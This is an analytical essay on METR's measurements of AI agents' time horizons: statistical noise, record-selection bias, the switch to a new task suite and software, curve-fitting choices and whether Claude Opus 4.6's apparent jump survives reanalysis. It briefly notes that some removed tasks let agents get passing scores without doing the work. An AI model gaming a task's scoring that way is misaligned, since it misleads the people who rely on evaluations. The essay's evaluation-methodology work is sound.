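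The critic also pointed out that the task descriptions are public and that many of the tasks involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers already train their models to do. A company could lengthen its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long but none of the six between two and four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity exercises.

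In the replies, one of METR's researchers argued that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because many other curves produce it too. Another commenter disputed the critic's claim that any model that solves one more task will almost automatically continue the trend, because whether it does depends on when the model is released. Others noted that the horizons are estimated from the whole task suite, and that the trend covers six years and also appears in other datasets. These are good defences of the long-run trend, but they don't make the individual steps of 2025 more reliable, and one of the defenders agreed that the current measurements are very noisy.

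Adding tasks reduces the noise slowly. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. METR's enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. With that suite, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Years, but not months

Critics argue that the measurement can distinguish models released years apart but not months apart. They point to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose intervals overlap substantially even though Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable in use. A METR researcher replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite, which all the models share, so the differences between models are generally significant. The researcher is right that overlapping intervals prove little, but the argument is more convincing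 for models released half a year apart than for consecutive record-setting models, where the expected gain is often smaller than the error of the comparison.

Measurement error matters less when two releases are further apart, because growth accumulates over time and the error does not. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow by more than eight doublings in three years, and an error of one doubling at either end hardly affects the estimated rate. In three months they grow by only 0.7 doublings, so the same error would be larger than the growth.

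An early version of METR's chart was based on models released within six months of each other. When METR extended that trend by 12 months, the 95% interval ran from 30 minutes to two years. METR then wrote the very short tasks so that it could include models from before 2023. A METR researcher gave this account in the comments on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a post by someone who had written one of the tasks.

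The contributor had repeated the analysis with only the fully private tasks. One of the paper's authors answered that using 32 of the 170 tasks makes the error bars about 2.3 times as wide, the square root of 170/32. Excluding the very short tasks also cut the usable data from six years to two, which tripled the error in the slope again. Together the two effects multiply the error by 6.9. Anyone looking for a bend within a single year has the same problem, because few tasks are near the horizon and the dates span a short period. METR's team is accordingly most confident that the trend is roughly exponential, less confident in the exact doubling time, and least confident in any single horizon.

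### Why records look better than they are

METR fits its trend to record releases, and a model is more likely to set a record if its measured horizon happens to come out high. Suppose several equally capable models appear at about the same time, and the chance error in each horizon has a standard deviation of half a doubling. If the errors are independent, the highest of two measured horizons will be about 1.2 times the true value on average, and the highest of five about 1.5 times. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, these factors fall to about 1.15 and 1.3, because the shared part of the error shifts every horizon by the same factor and doesn't affect which model comes out highest.

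In its March note, METR warns of the same effect in the human times. Extreme values "are likely to be exaggerated", so the longest tasks probably take people less time than recorded.

This selection can make steady improvement look like a series of steps. If a release's measured horizon is too high by chance, it may enter the record series, and slightly better models that follow may fail to beat it and be left out. The chart then shows a jump followed by a plateau. A release whose measured horizon is too low by chance drops out of the series.

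An upward bias affects the growth rate only if it changes over time. This bias grows with the number of models that could set the record, and METR measured far more leading models in 2025 than in 2023. If that inflated the end of the series by 0.3 doublings, it would account for about 5% of the 6.5 doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. An error of that size hardly matters for the long-run trend, but it does matter for single steps, since the expected growth was only 0.4 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 and 0.9 between o3 and GPT-5.

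Picking out the largest step in the series selects for luck a second time. METR's January 2026 comparison had 11 record releases on the enlarged suite, and so ten steps. If each step independently had a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there would be a 40% chance that at least one did. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a correction called Holm's procedure, which tests the most significant of ten results at a level of 0.5% instead of 5%. For the step to o3, the largest departure from the trend in 2025, this raises the required ratio from 1.4 to 1.7 at a correlation of 0.8. The observed step was 1.5 times the expected one, so it no longer passes even under that favourable assumption.

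## Can the choice of tasks create or hide a jump?

Testing two models on the same tasks removes part of the noise, but the ratio between their time horizons holds only for those tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced its task suite and remeasured older models. The models hadn't changed, so differences between the old and new values show how much horizons, and the ratios between them, depend on the choice of tasks.

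### The same models on a new suite

METR started from the 170 tasks of TH1, removed 15 and added 73. It also updated 53 of the remaining tasks, giving 27 a new definition, 13 a new human time and 13 both. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, fewer than half, are identical in both suites. METR generally removed or changed a task because its description was confusing, because agents could easily get a passing score without doing the work, or because the scoring program had errors. The added tasks came from HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, and had passed quality checks too late for the original paper.

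The horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The horizon fell 35% for GPT-4's March 2023 version and 57% for its November version. Among the 2025 models, it rose 7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, 18% for Claude Opus 4, 29% for o3 and 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, or about a quarter more doublings per year.

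METR estimated those two doubling times from overlapping but not identical sets of models, so part of the difference could come from which models it measured again. Comparing the same models on both suites shows that this has little effect. Six record releases have a value on both suites in METR's comparison: the two GPT-4 versions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A straight line through their TH1 values gives a doubling time of 172 days, and one through their TH1.1 values gives 137 days, which is also about 20% shorter.

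This fall comes mostly from the shorter time horizons TH1.1 gives the two oldest models, both versions of GPT-4, and less from the longer ones it gives the four 2025 models. Updating only the GPT-4 values reduces the doubling time since 2023 from 172 to 145 days, while updating only the 2025 models' values reduces it to 161 days.

With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, because values fell in the middle of the series and rose at the end, which left the average slope unchanged. These changes made the series a little less straight, so the apparent speed-up became sharper.

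METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which can easily happen when a suite grows without rigid selection criteria. The 131-day figure is just inside TH1's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval covers the variation expected from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and two suites that share so many tasks should normally give closer estimates.

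Replacing tasks can change the measured growth rate even if no one makes a mistake. Suppose METR replaces a five-minute task that AI models find easy with a five-minute task that they find hard. GPT-4 fails the new task, so its horizon falls. GPT-5 passes both, so its horizon hardly changes, and progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 now looks faster. Replacing a hard four-hour task with an easy one has the same effect, because it raises GPT-5's horizon without changing GPT-4's. The opposite substitutions would make progress look slower.

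The choice of tasks can also favour one developer. When the suite changed from TH1 to TH1.1, the measured horizons of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 rose by 29% and 55%, while those of the three Anthropic models rose by between 7% and 18%. Five models are too few to rule out chance. But the two companies traded the record in 2025, so a suite that slightly favours one company's models can turn an ordinary step into a large one. For example, the steps to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 swapped ranks in size between the two suites.

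The slower growth on TH1 could still be the less accurate figure. METR regards TH1.1 as the better suite, and the flawed tasks in TH1 may have hidden part of a real speed-up. METR has published the results for both suites, so other researchers could apply only the additions, only the removals or only the updates, then repeat the fit to see which of them changed the trend.

### New tasks or new software?

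METR switched its software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time as it changed its tasks. The software includes the scaffold and prompts the agent works with, so the switch could also affect the measured horizons. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of those five on the new tasks with both programs. Those three therefore have results for all four combinations of tasks and software. The last row of the table gives the ratio of o3's horizon to that of GPT-4o, which was released eleven months earlier.

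| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |
| Ratio of o3 to GPT-4o | 10 | 13 | 19 | 24 |

Both changes made progress from GPT-4o to o3 look faster. The new software raised the ratio by a factor of about 1.25 and the new tasks raised it by a factor of nearly 2, so the tasks account for roughly three-quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale. The exact share is uncertain because METR rounded GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks to whole minutes. Together, the two changes shortened the time horizon's doubling time between these models from 101 days in the first column to 74 days in the last.

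Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is almost the same in all four columns. o3's horizon rose because of the new tasks; the new software alone would have lowered it. GPT-4o's horizon fell by about a third when METR changed either the software or the tasks, and only slightly more when it changed both, so the fall has no single cause.

In METR's task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o, like o3, scored significantly higher with Vivaria, while the three Claude models did not. This suggests that Vivaria's scaffold suited the two OpenAI models slightly better. Average scores were higher with Vivaria on 51 tasks and with Inspect on 31, but the difference was significant on only three. METR found no pattern among the tasks with the largest differences. It concluded that most of the changes in horizons come from the new tasks and from chance variation between runs, and that the software explains a relatively small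 share.

METR measured the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks with the old software, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Its horizon still fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, so the move to Inspect cannot explain the drop.

### How human time converts into difficulty for AI

The mix of tasks also matters because of how METR fits its success curve. METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested this straight-line assumption in October 2026 on all 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI agents.

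They started from a simplified version of METR's fit, in which every agent has the same slope:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the agent's ability, and β is the slope, which is the same for all agents. The horizon h is the time at which the right-hand side is zero, so log₂ h = α/β. METR found in March that a shared slope predicted unseen results better than its own method, which gives each agent a separate slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on 11 of 12 measures and used the shared-slope model as their baseline.

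They then replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, made of cubic curves joined smoothly at four points, and it can stay flat but never fall as human time rises. All 26 agents share the same f, so each agent's results help determine its shape. METR had already tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, but these did no better than the straight line, probably because one agent's results contain too little information to fit so many parameters.

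A second, more elaborate fit gives each task its own difficulty, which combines f(log₂ t) with a deviation shared by the task's family and one specific to the task. The fit also allows repeated runs of one task to agree more often than independent runs would.

In both fits, difficulty rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. For the AI agents in the data, a typical 25-minute task was about as hard as a typical 3-minute one. METR's straight line keeps rising through this range, so it overstates how much those tasks differ in difficulty.

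A more flexible curve will always match the data it was fitted to at least as well as a less flexible one, so Nguyen and Fithian judged the curves on data held back from the fitting. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each curve to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held back once. Splitting by family keeps nearly identical tasks from appearing in both the fitting data and the test data. Two of their four scores measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the other two directly measure the quality of the 50% and 80% horizons. They calculated three versions of each score, which weighted large task families differently.

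Both new fits scored better than the baseline on all 12 combinations. The improvement came mostly from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual models it was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes from pooling all 26. The three success curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the reanalysis has little bearing on the steps between o3, GPT-5 and later releases, and much more on the rise from GPT-4 to the first reasoning models.

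The shape of f also depends on the tasks in the suite, so the flat stretch could be elsewhere or absent on another set of problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It warns that the fitted horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks, and describes them as summaries of one benchmark rather than constants of a model.

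In some fields, how long a task takes humans barely predicts whether a model succeeds at it. METR found only a low correlation between the two on tasks that involve understanding videos. OpenAI had a similar result with SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price did not correlate with the model's success rate, although METR would have expected price to be a decent proxy for hours of work. In such a field, a tenfold rise in the time horizon could reflect a very small improvement.

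### How a flat stretch can turn steady progress into a jump

Nguyen and Fithian's main example compares two tenfold increases in the horizon, from 3 to 30 minutes and from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which take up equal space on METR's chart. The first requires only a small gain in ability because it lies almost entirely within the flat stretch. The second requires a much larger gain because longer tasks are steadily harder in that range.

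Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds only a quarter of a unit. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes then takes 0.8 units of ability, and raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes 3.3. If AI ability grows by one unit every six months, the first tenfold increase takes five months and the second almost twenty.

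The next table shows such a steadily improving series of models. A model's true horizon is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The last row shows the horizon an analyst would estimate by assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line from one-minute to 128-minute tasks.

| | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
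| True horizon | 1 min | 2 min | 32 min | 64 min | 128 min |
| Horizon with a straight-line conversion | 1 min | 3.4 min | 11 min | 38 min | 128 min |

The true horizon grows 16-fold between month 6 and month 12, which looks like a jump, although the models improve no faster than before. With the straight-line conversion, the horizon rises by a factor of 3.4 every time, so there is no jump. This conversion gets the month-12 model's horizon wrong by a factor of almost three, but it correctly shows the steady growth in ability.

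METR's published values behave much more like the last row than like the true horizons. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability scores from their second fit, which do not use the conversion into human time, and rescaled them linearly to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own fit did.

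The match arises because a model's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, and the straight line is nearly right outside the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR may have been measuring ability all along without intending to. They argue that if the conversion is curved, these values should not be called time horizons, though they would still be useful measurements.

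GPT-4o's measured horizon was about 5 minutes and o1's, seven months later, was about 40, so the models of 2024 crossed almost the whole flat stretch. If METR's values were true horizons, a small gain in ability could have produced most of that eightfold rise. But the values closely follow the ability scores, so the scores must also have risen unusually fast in those months. The flat stretch therefore does not by itself explain away the speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

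When the data cover a very wide range, an R² of 0.996 can still leave sizeable differences between individual values. If the compared horizons run from a few seconds to more than half a day, METR's values could still typically differ from the rescaled scores by about 20%. That hardly affects a growth rate over years, but it is a noticeable part of a 1.5-fold or 2-fold step between two releases. The ability scores also come from the TH1.1 tasks, so if those tasks happen to suit newer models, the scores will show the same advantage. They remove only the distortion from the conversion into human time.

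Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty. In the reanalysis *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the harder tasks of a given length lower a horizon more than the easier ones raise it. METR's curve doesn't model this variation, so its values describe a task of typical difficulty for its length. The reanalysis treats the correction as a shift in the level of the whole series, which moves forecasts by no more than about a year and doesn't change the steps between releases.

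### Long tasks that nobody has timed

Human completion times are uncertain for the long tasks that matter most for measuring recent models. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer in TH1.1, compared with six of 14 in TH1. The other 26 lengths in TH1.1, about 84%, are estimates, because nobody tried the task under timed conditions or everyone who did failed. Roughly 20% of the shorter tasks have estimated lengths.

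METR checked the accuracy of such estimates on tasks that had both an earlier estimate and successful timed attempts. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the average of 26 such estimates, taken on a logarithmic scale, would typically be off by only about 20 to 25%. METR found that adding independent errors to the human times had minimal effect on the trend.

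Errors in the estimated task lengths don't cancel out if they all go in the same direction. Suppose the estimators put every long task at twice its real length. A model with a true horizon of ten minutes fails nearly all of those tasks, so the mistake barely affects its measured horizon. A model with a true horizon of eight hours passes many of them, so its measured horizon rises towards 16 hours. As the leading models start to pass the estimated tasks, their measured horizons therefore grow faster than their true ones.

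After that, the error is roughly the same for every new model, and measured growth returns to the real rate. Measured horizons would end up too high by up to one doubling, with the rise spread over the releases that crossed from timed tasks to estimated ones. If the overestimate grew with task length, the chart would show a bend instead. Estimates that were too short would have the opposite effect and could hide a real jump.

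In its January note on the measure's limits, METR credits this concern to METR's Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that a systematic error in the long tasks could lead the organization to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. METR explains that such an error would affect the long-run trend less, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, and a twofold error at the long end is small compared with that range. During 2025, however, the horizon grew by only 2.4 doublings, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. An error that added a full doubling by the end of that period would account for about 40% of the growth.

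Researchers don't know which way the error goes, because there are reasons to expect either. METR has warned that noise tends to make the longest recorded times too long. To check how much this matters, it set the length of every task above eight hours to eight hours, and the horizons of recent models fell by only 10 to 15%. Extreme overestimates at the top of the range therefore can't be the main source of the recent growth. But the check can't detect errors in tasks recorded at eight hours or less, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

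ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts METR leaves out raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. This correction would affect the steps only if it differed between releases.

ErnestScribbler raises the further possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. They would have finished those tasks faster than the people who did the easier ones could have, so the harder tasks would look too short and the strongest models' time horizons would be underestimated. Real growth would then be faster than measured. The available data aren't enough to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed.

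In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more generally that the human completion times come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. Such a bias would distort the size of a jump only if it differed between short and long tasks.

METR has timings for only five of the 31 long tasks, so it can't tell whether the estimates for the rest are too high on average. More timed attempts would help most, but an eight-hour task is expensive to time because each attempt takes a professional at least a full working day, and many attempts may fail and give no usable time.

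### Tasks that a program can score

A program can score every task in the suites behind METR's published trend. Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of automatic check, so developers can use similar tasks to train models. Progress on such tasks may therefore be faster, and perhaps more abrupt, than on work that takes judgement to assess. METR also mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but may manage within one or two years. It accepts that this could bias the selection, even though it tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models.

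In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relays these results from MIT Technology Review, the continuing exponential growth was on tasks with an automatic check. A jump on those tasks could therefore leave performance on open-ended work almost unchanged.

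The November update's longer tasks also go beyond TH1.1, which stops at about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the roughly straight-line relation between human time and difficulty is not guaranteed to continue beyond that range. Horizons could rise sharply after a modest improvement in models if difficulty increases slowly from 30 hours to 100, or stall while models keep improving if it increases steeply. METR would also have to run older models on the new tasks, as it did in January, to separate changes in the models from changes in the suite.

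## How much of Claude Opus 4.6's apparent jump depends on the analysis?

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest candidate for a jump by a single release. Its time horizon of about 12 hours was roughly twice that of GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier. In 56 days, time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.3 at METR's 131-day doubling time, or 1.5 at its 89-day doubling time. Opus 4.6 therefore doubled the record about 75 days early by the first estimate and 33 days early by the second.

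METR published estimates for both models before it corrected its regularization mistake on 3 March 2026, so the factor of two needs checking. METR originally estimated 6 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5.2 and about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 2.2. METR says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so GPT-5.2's corrected horizon is between 5.3 and 6.6 hours and the corrected ratio is between 1.8 and 2.3. A month after the correction, Lee also described Opus 4.6's horizon as twice GPT-5.2's. The calculations below use 6 hours for GPT-5.2.

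In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Alexander Barry re-estimated Opus 4.6's horizon in many ways. He focused on this model because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, where data are sparse and the assumptions matter most.

### The regularization mistake

Until the correction, METR's fitting software subtracted a penalty for steep slopes. It maximized

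C × log-likelihood − β²

where β is the curve's slope, the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability of the observed results, and C was 10. The penalty made every success curve slightly flatter than the results justified. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

Flattening a curve also moves the point where it crosses 50%. The curve shifts least at the task lengths where the model has most of its data. For a strong model, these are mostly shorter than its horizon, because the suite has few longer tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The penalty therefore lengthened strong models' horizons. Weak models have most of their data on tasks longer than their horizons, so the penalty shortened their horizons. Models in between changed little.

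The slope also determines the 80% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 in the formula for the success curve gives (t/h)^β = 1/4, and so

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Opus 4.6's corrected horizons are 11 hours 59 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.6. At that slope, the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, because (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 0.1. At a slope of 1, it would be a quarter. Before the correction, the 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes and the implied slope was about 0.53.

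The next table gives the success rates on the two curves, calculated from these horizons and slopes.

| Human time of the task | 15 min | 1 h | 2 h 40 min | 12 h | 24 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction (horizon 14.5 h) | 90% | 80% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| After the correction (horizon 12 h) | 91% | 81% | 71% | 50% | 40% |

The curves differ by less than four percentage points anywhere in the range of METR's tasks, but their horizons differ by two and a half hours. Near its midpoint, a logistic curve with slope β falls by about β/4 for each unit increase in ln t. An error of one percentage point in the success rate therefore changes the horizon by a fraction of about 0.04/β, or 7% when β is 0.6. A flatter curve has a smaller β, so small details of the analysis change its horizon more.

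### Failures on very easy tasks

AI agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the logistic curve fits such failures poorly. If a model has a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task. With a slope of 0.6, a failure on that task is about 14 times as probable, while a success is only 2% less probable. One failure can therefore be as much evidence for the lower slope as about 150 successes are for the higher one.

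Results on very long tasks could counteract the flattening, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. So failures on tasks that take a person a minute can lengthen a horizon measured in hours.

Barry tested this by counting every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply a slope above 0.9. Among the models in the note, only Opus 4.6 had a large drop in its 50% horizon, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

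The failures were real, so nine hours is not a better estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon. But the test shows that a new release can appear to jump partly because it does worse than expected on easy tasks.

### Other success curves

Barry also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One caps the chance of success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task is never treated as extremely unlikely. Another uses a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long machines last. Several others reduce the influence of extreme results or let the data determine the curve's shape. Reasonable choices shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by up to 35% from the standard estimate, a factor of about 1.5. Its 80% horizon varied by a factor of two. Other models' horizons generally changed less.

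When METR tested the methods on task families held back from the fitting, the logistic curve with the same slope for all models predicted best. The old penalty had pulled the models' slopes towards zero. Barry pulled them towards their average instead, and the predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, which led him to use the same slope for every model.

The noise-corrected values in Barry's note imply a shared slope of about 0.84. With that slope, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 8.4 hours and its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 36 minutes. Its horizon falls so far with the shared slope because its own slope, 0.6, is much flatter.

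Better predictions on average don't prove that 8.4 hours is right for this model. In Nguyen and Fithian's comparison, METR's separate slopes did better on only one measure, which scores the 50% horizon directly and weights every task equally. The shared slope did better on the same score under the other two weightings. Opus 4.6 may also really have a flatter curve than other models, if it gained more on long tasks than on short ones, and a shared slope would hide that difference.

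### Public research tasks

Leaving out the 34 public tasks shortens Opus 4.6's horizon more than any other single change, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mainly from tasks in RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had improved greatly over Claude Opus 4.5.

When tasks are public, a developer may have trained its model on them. Anthropic told METR that it had not, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized the tasks. In RE-Bench tasks, the model tries to get the best possible result, such as the fastest program, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well at that kind of work in Anthropic's own tests. The gain therefore seems real but concentrated in one kind of task, which makes up an important part of the suite's longer tasks.

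Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the original estimate from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. By the calculation given earlier, one task typically moved a leading model's horizon by only about 10% in 2025.

### Errors in the human times

Random errors in human times flatten the success curve too. If METR records a two-hour task as eight hours long, a model will seem better at eight-hour tasks than it is, and the reverse error will make it seem worse at two-hour tasks. For a model near the top of the suite, the flatter curve again lengthens the 50% horizon.

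Nobody can remove these errors from the data, so Barry estimated their effect by adding more. The method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Estimate how large the existing errors are, from tasks with several timed attempts and from tasks with both an expert's estimate and timed attempts.
2. Multiply the recorded times by further random errors of a chosen strength and refit the success curve, using 200 altered data sets for each strength.
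3. Find how the horizon changes on average as the added errors grow.
4. Extend that relationship backwards to the point where the data would contain no errors.

The relationship Barry fitted implies that doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen Opus 4.6's horizon by more than half on average. Extending the relationship back to zero error shortens the horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. In individual data sets, however, adding errors about as large as those already present lengthened the horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150%. Barry thinks a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60% is possible for the leading models.

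Zhao, who applied SIMEX to a different quantity estimated from METR's data, shows that the method can overcorrect. SIMEX assumes that recorded times scatter around the true ones, as the times of human attempts do. If the true times scatter around the recorded ones, adding errors still produces a similar trend, but extending that trend backwards corrects for a bias that doesn't exist. Expert estimates may partly behave this way, and they are the only times available for most of the longest tasks.

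The corrections for errors and for the shape of the curve also overlap. This table combines them for Opus 4.6, in hours. The figures after correction come from Barry's note, and most of the others follow from its percentage changes.

| Success curve | All tasks | All tasks, errors corrected | Private tasks | Private tasks, errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
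| Logistic capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |

With all tasks included, the correction brings the four horizons to within about an hour of each other. It shortens them by 36 to 39% when each model has its own slope, but by only 6% when the models share one. Most of the reduction therefore comes from undoing a flat slope, which the shared-slope fit already does, so multiplying the two reductions together would count the same effect twice.

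All 16 values are within METR's confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the corrected estimate, but all 15 alternatives are lower than that estimate. The interval mostly reflects which tasks happened to be in the suite, so it does not show that these analysis choices tend to lower the estimate.

### Do the jumps recur at 80%?

If Opus 4.6 had improved equally on tasks of every length, its 80% horizon should have jumped too. METR finds very similar long-run trends at the two success rates, so the expected steps are the same for both. The next table compares the two rates for five pairs of releases. All values come from TH1.1 and predate the correction, so no corrected horizon is compared with an uncorrected one.

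| Step | Days between | Expected at 131 days | Observed at 50% | Observed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon was 63 minutes, up from 55 for GPT-5.2, which is a smaller increase than the trend predicts. Its increase over Anthropic's previous model was exactly on trend. Correcting the regularization still doesn't produce a jump at 80%. Opus 4.6's corrected horizon is 70 minutes, and GPT-5.2's is probably at least 55, since the correction generally raised 80% horizons. That would make Opus 4.6's horizon at most about 1.3 times GPT-5.2's.

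Claude Opus 4.5 shows the same pattern. On METR's first task suite, its 50% horizon was 1.7 times as long as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, but its 80% horizon was shorter, at 27 minutes (the figure The Decoder noted) compared with 32. A commenter suggested at the time that failures on very short tasks were lowering Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed every task shorter than a minute.

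o3's jump, by contrast, does recur at 80% on TH1.1. After o3 the two series separate. From o3 to Opus 4.6, the record at 50% doubled about every 104 days, while the 80% horizon doubled about every 212. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* likewise describes the 80% series as returning to its earlier slope after o3.

The 80% horizon is not an independent check, because it comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon. Applying the formula for the 80% horizon to two successive models gives

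step at 80% = step at 50% × 4^(1/β₁ − 1/β₂)

where β₁ is the older model's slope and β₂ the newer one's. Before the correction, GPT-5.2 had a slope of about 0.70 and Opus 4.6 about 0.53. The last factor is then about 0.52, which turns the step of 2.2 into one of 1.1. If failures on easy tasks or errors in the human times made Opus 4.6's slope too flat, the step at 50% is too large and the step at 80% too small. If the slopes are right, the jump is real, but only on tasks where the model still fails often. Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would have noticed little of it.

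Individual 80% horizons are also very uncertain. Zhao cites a reanalysis that allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, which changed these horizons by about a factor of ten. The steps between models would stay the same only if every model's horizon changed by the same factor.

### Re-estimating GPT-5.2 as well

A change in the analysis can alter both models' horizons, and it shrinks the step from GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6 only if it reduces Opus 4.6's horizon by a larger percentage. So although some of the lower estimates for Opus 4.6 are shorter than GPT-5.2's 6 hours, they don't show that Opus 4.6 was no better.

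Barry's note gives precise figures for Opus 4.6 but mostly general statements about the other models, so the table uses those statements to estimate a range for the step. Where they don't show how far GPT-5.2's horizon would fall, one end of the range assumes no change and the other assumes the same percentage fall as for Opus 4.6.

| Change in the analysis | Claude Opus 4.6 | Other models | Step from GPT-5.2 |
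|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 h | – | 2.0 |
| Tasks longer than 8 h counted as 8 h | 10–11 h | recent ones 10–15% lower | about 2.0 |
| All runs under 15 min counted as passes | 9 h | little change | about 1.5 |
| Shared slope | 8.4 h | generally smaller changes | 1.4–2.0 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | generally within 5–10% | 1.1–1.3 |
| Errors in human times corrected, standard curve | 7.6 h | little change before Opus 4.5 | 1.3–2.0 |

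The shared slope gives the fairest comparison because it keeps all the real results and predicted held-out tasks best. GPT-5.2's own slope was closer to the shared one than Opus 4.6's was, so switching to the shared slope should lower GPT-5.2's horizon by less. If GPT-5.2's horizon fell by up to 10%, Opus 4.6's would be 1.4 to 1.6 times as long. Opus 4.6 would then be one to four weeks ahead of the 131-day trend, instead of eleven weeks, and at most a day ahead of the 89-day trend.

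Using only private tasks removes the jump entirely, but it also discards real successes on RE-Bench. Correcting for errors in the human times might remove it too, though that depends on how much of the correction also applies to GPT-5.2. METR's run data are public, so others could at least determine the effect of the shared slope by fitting both models the same way.

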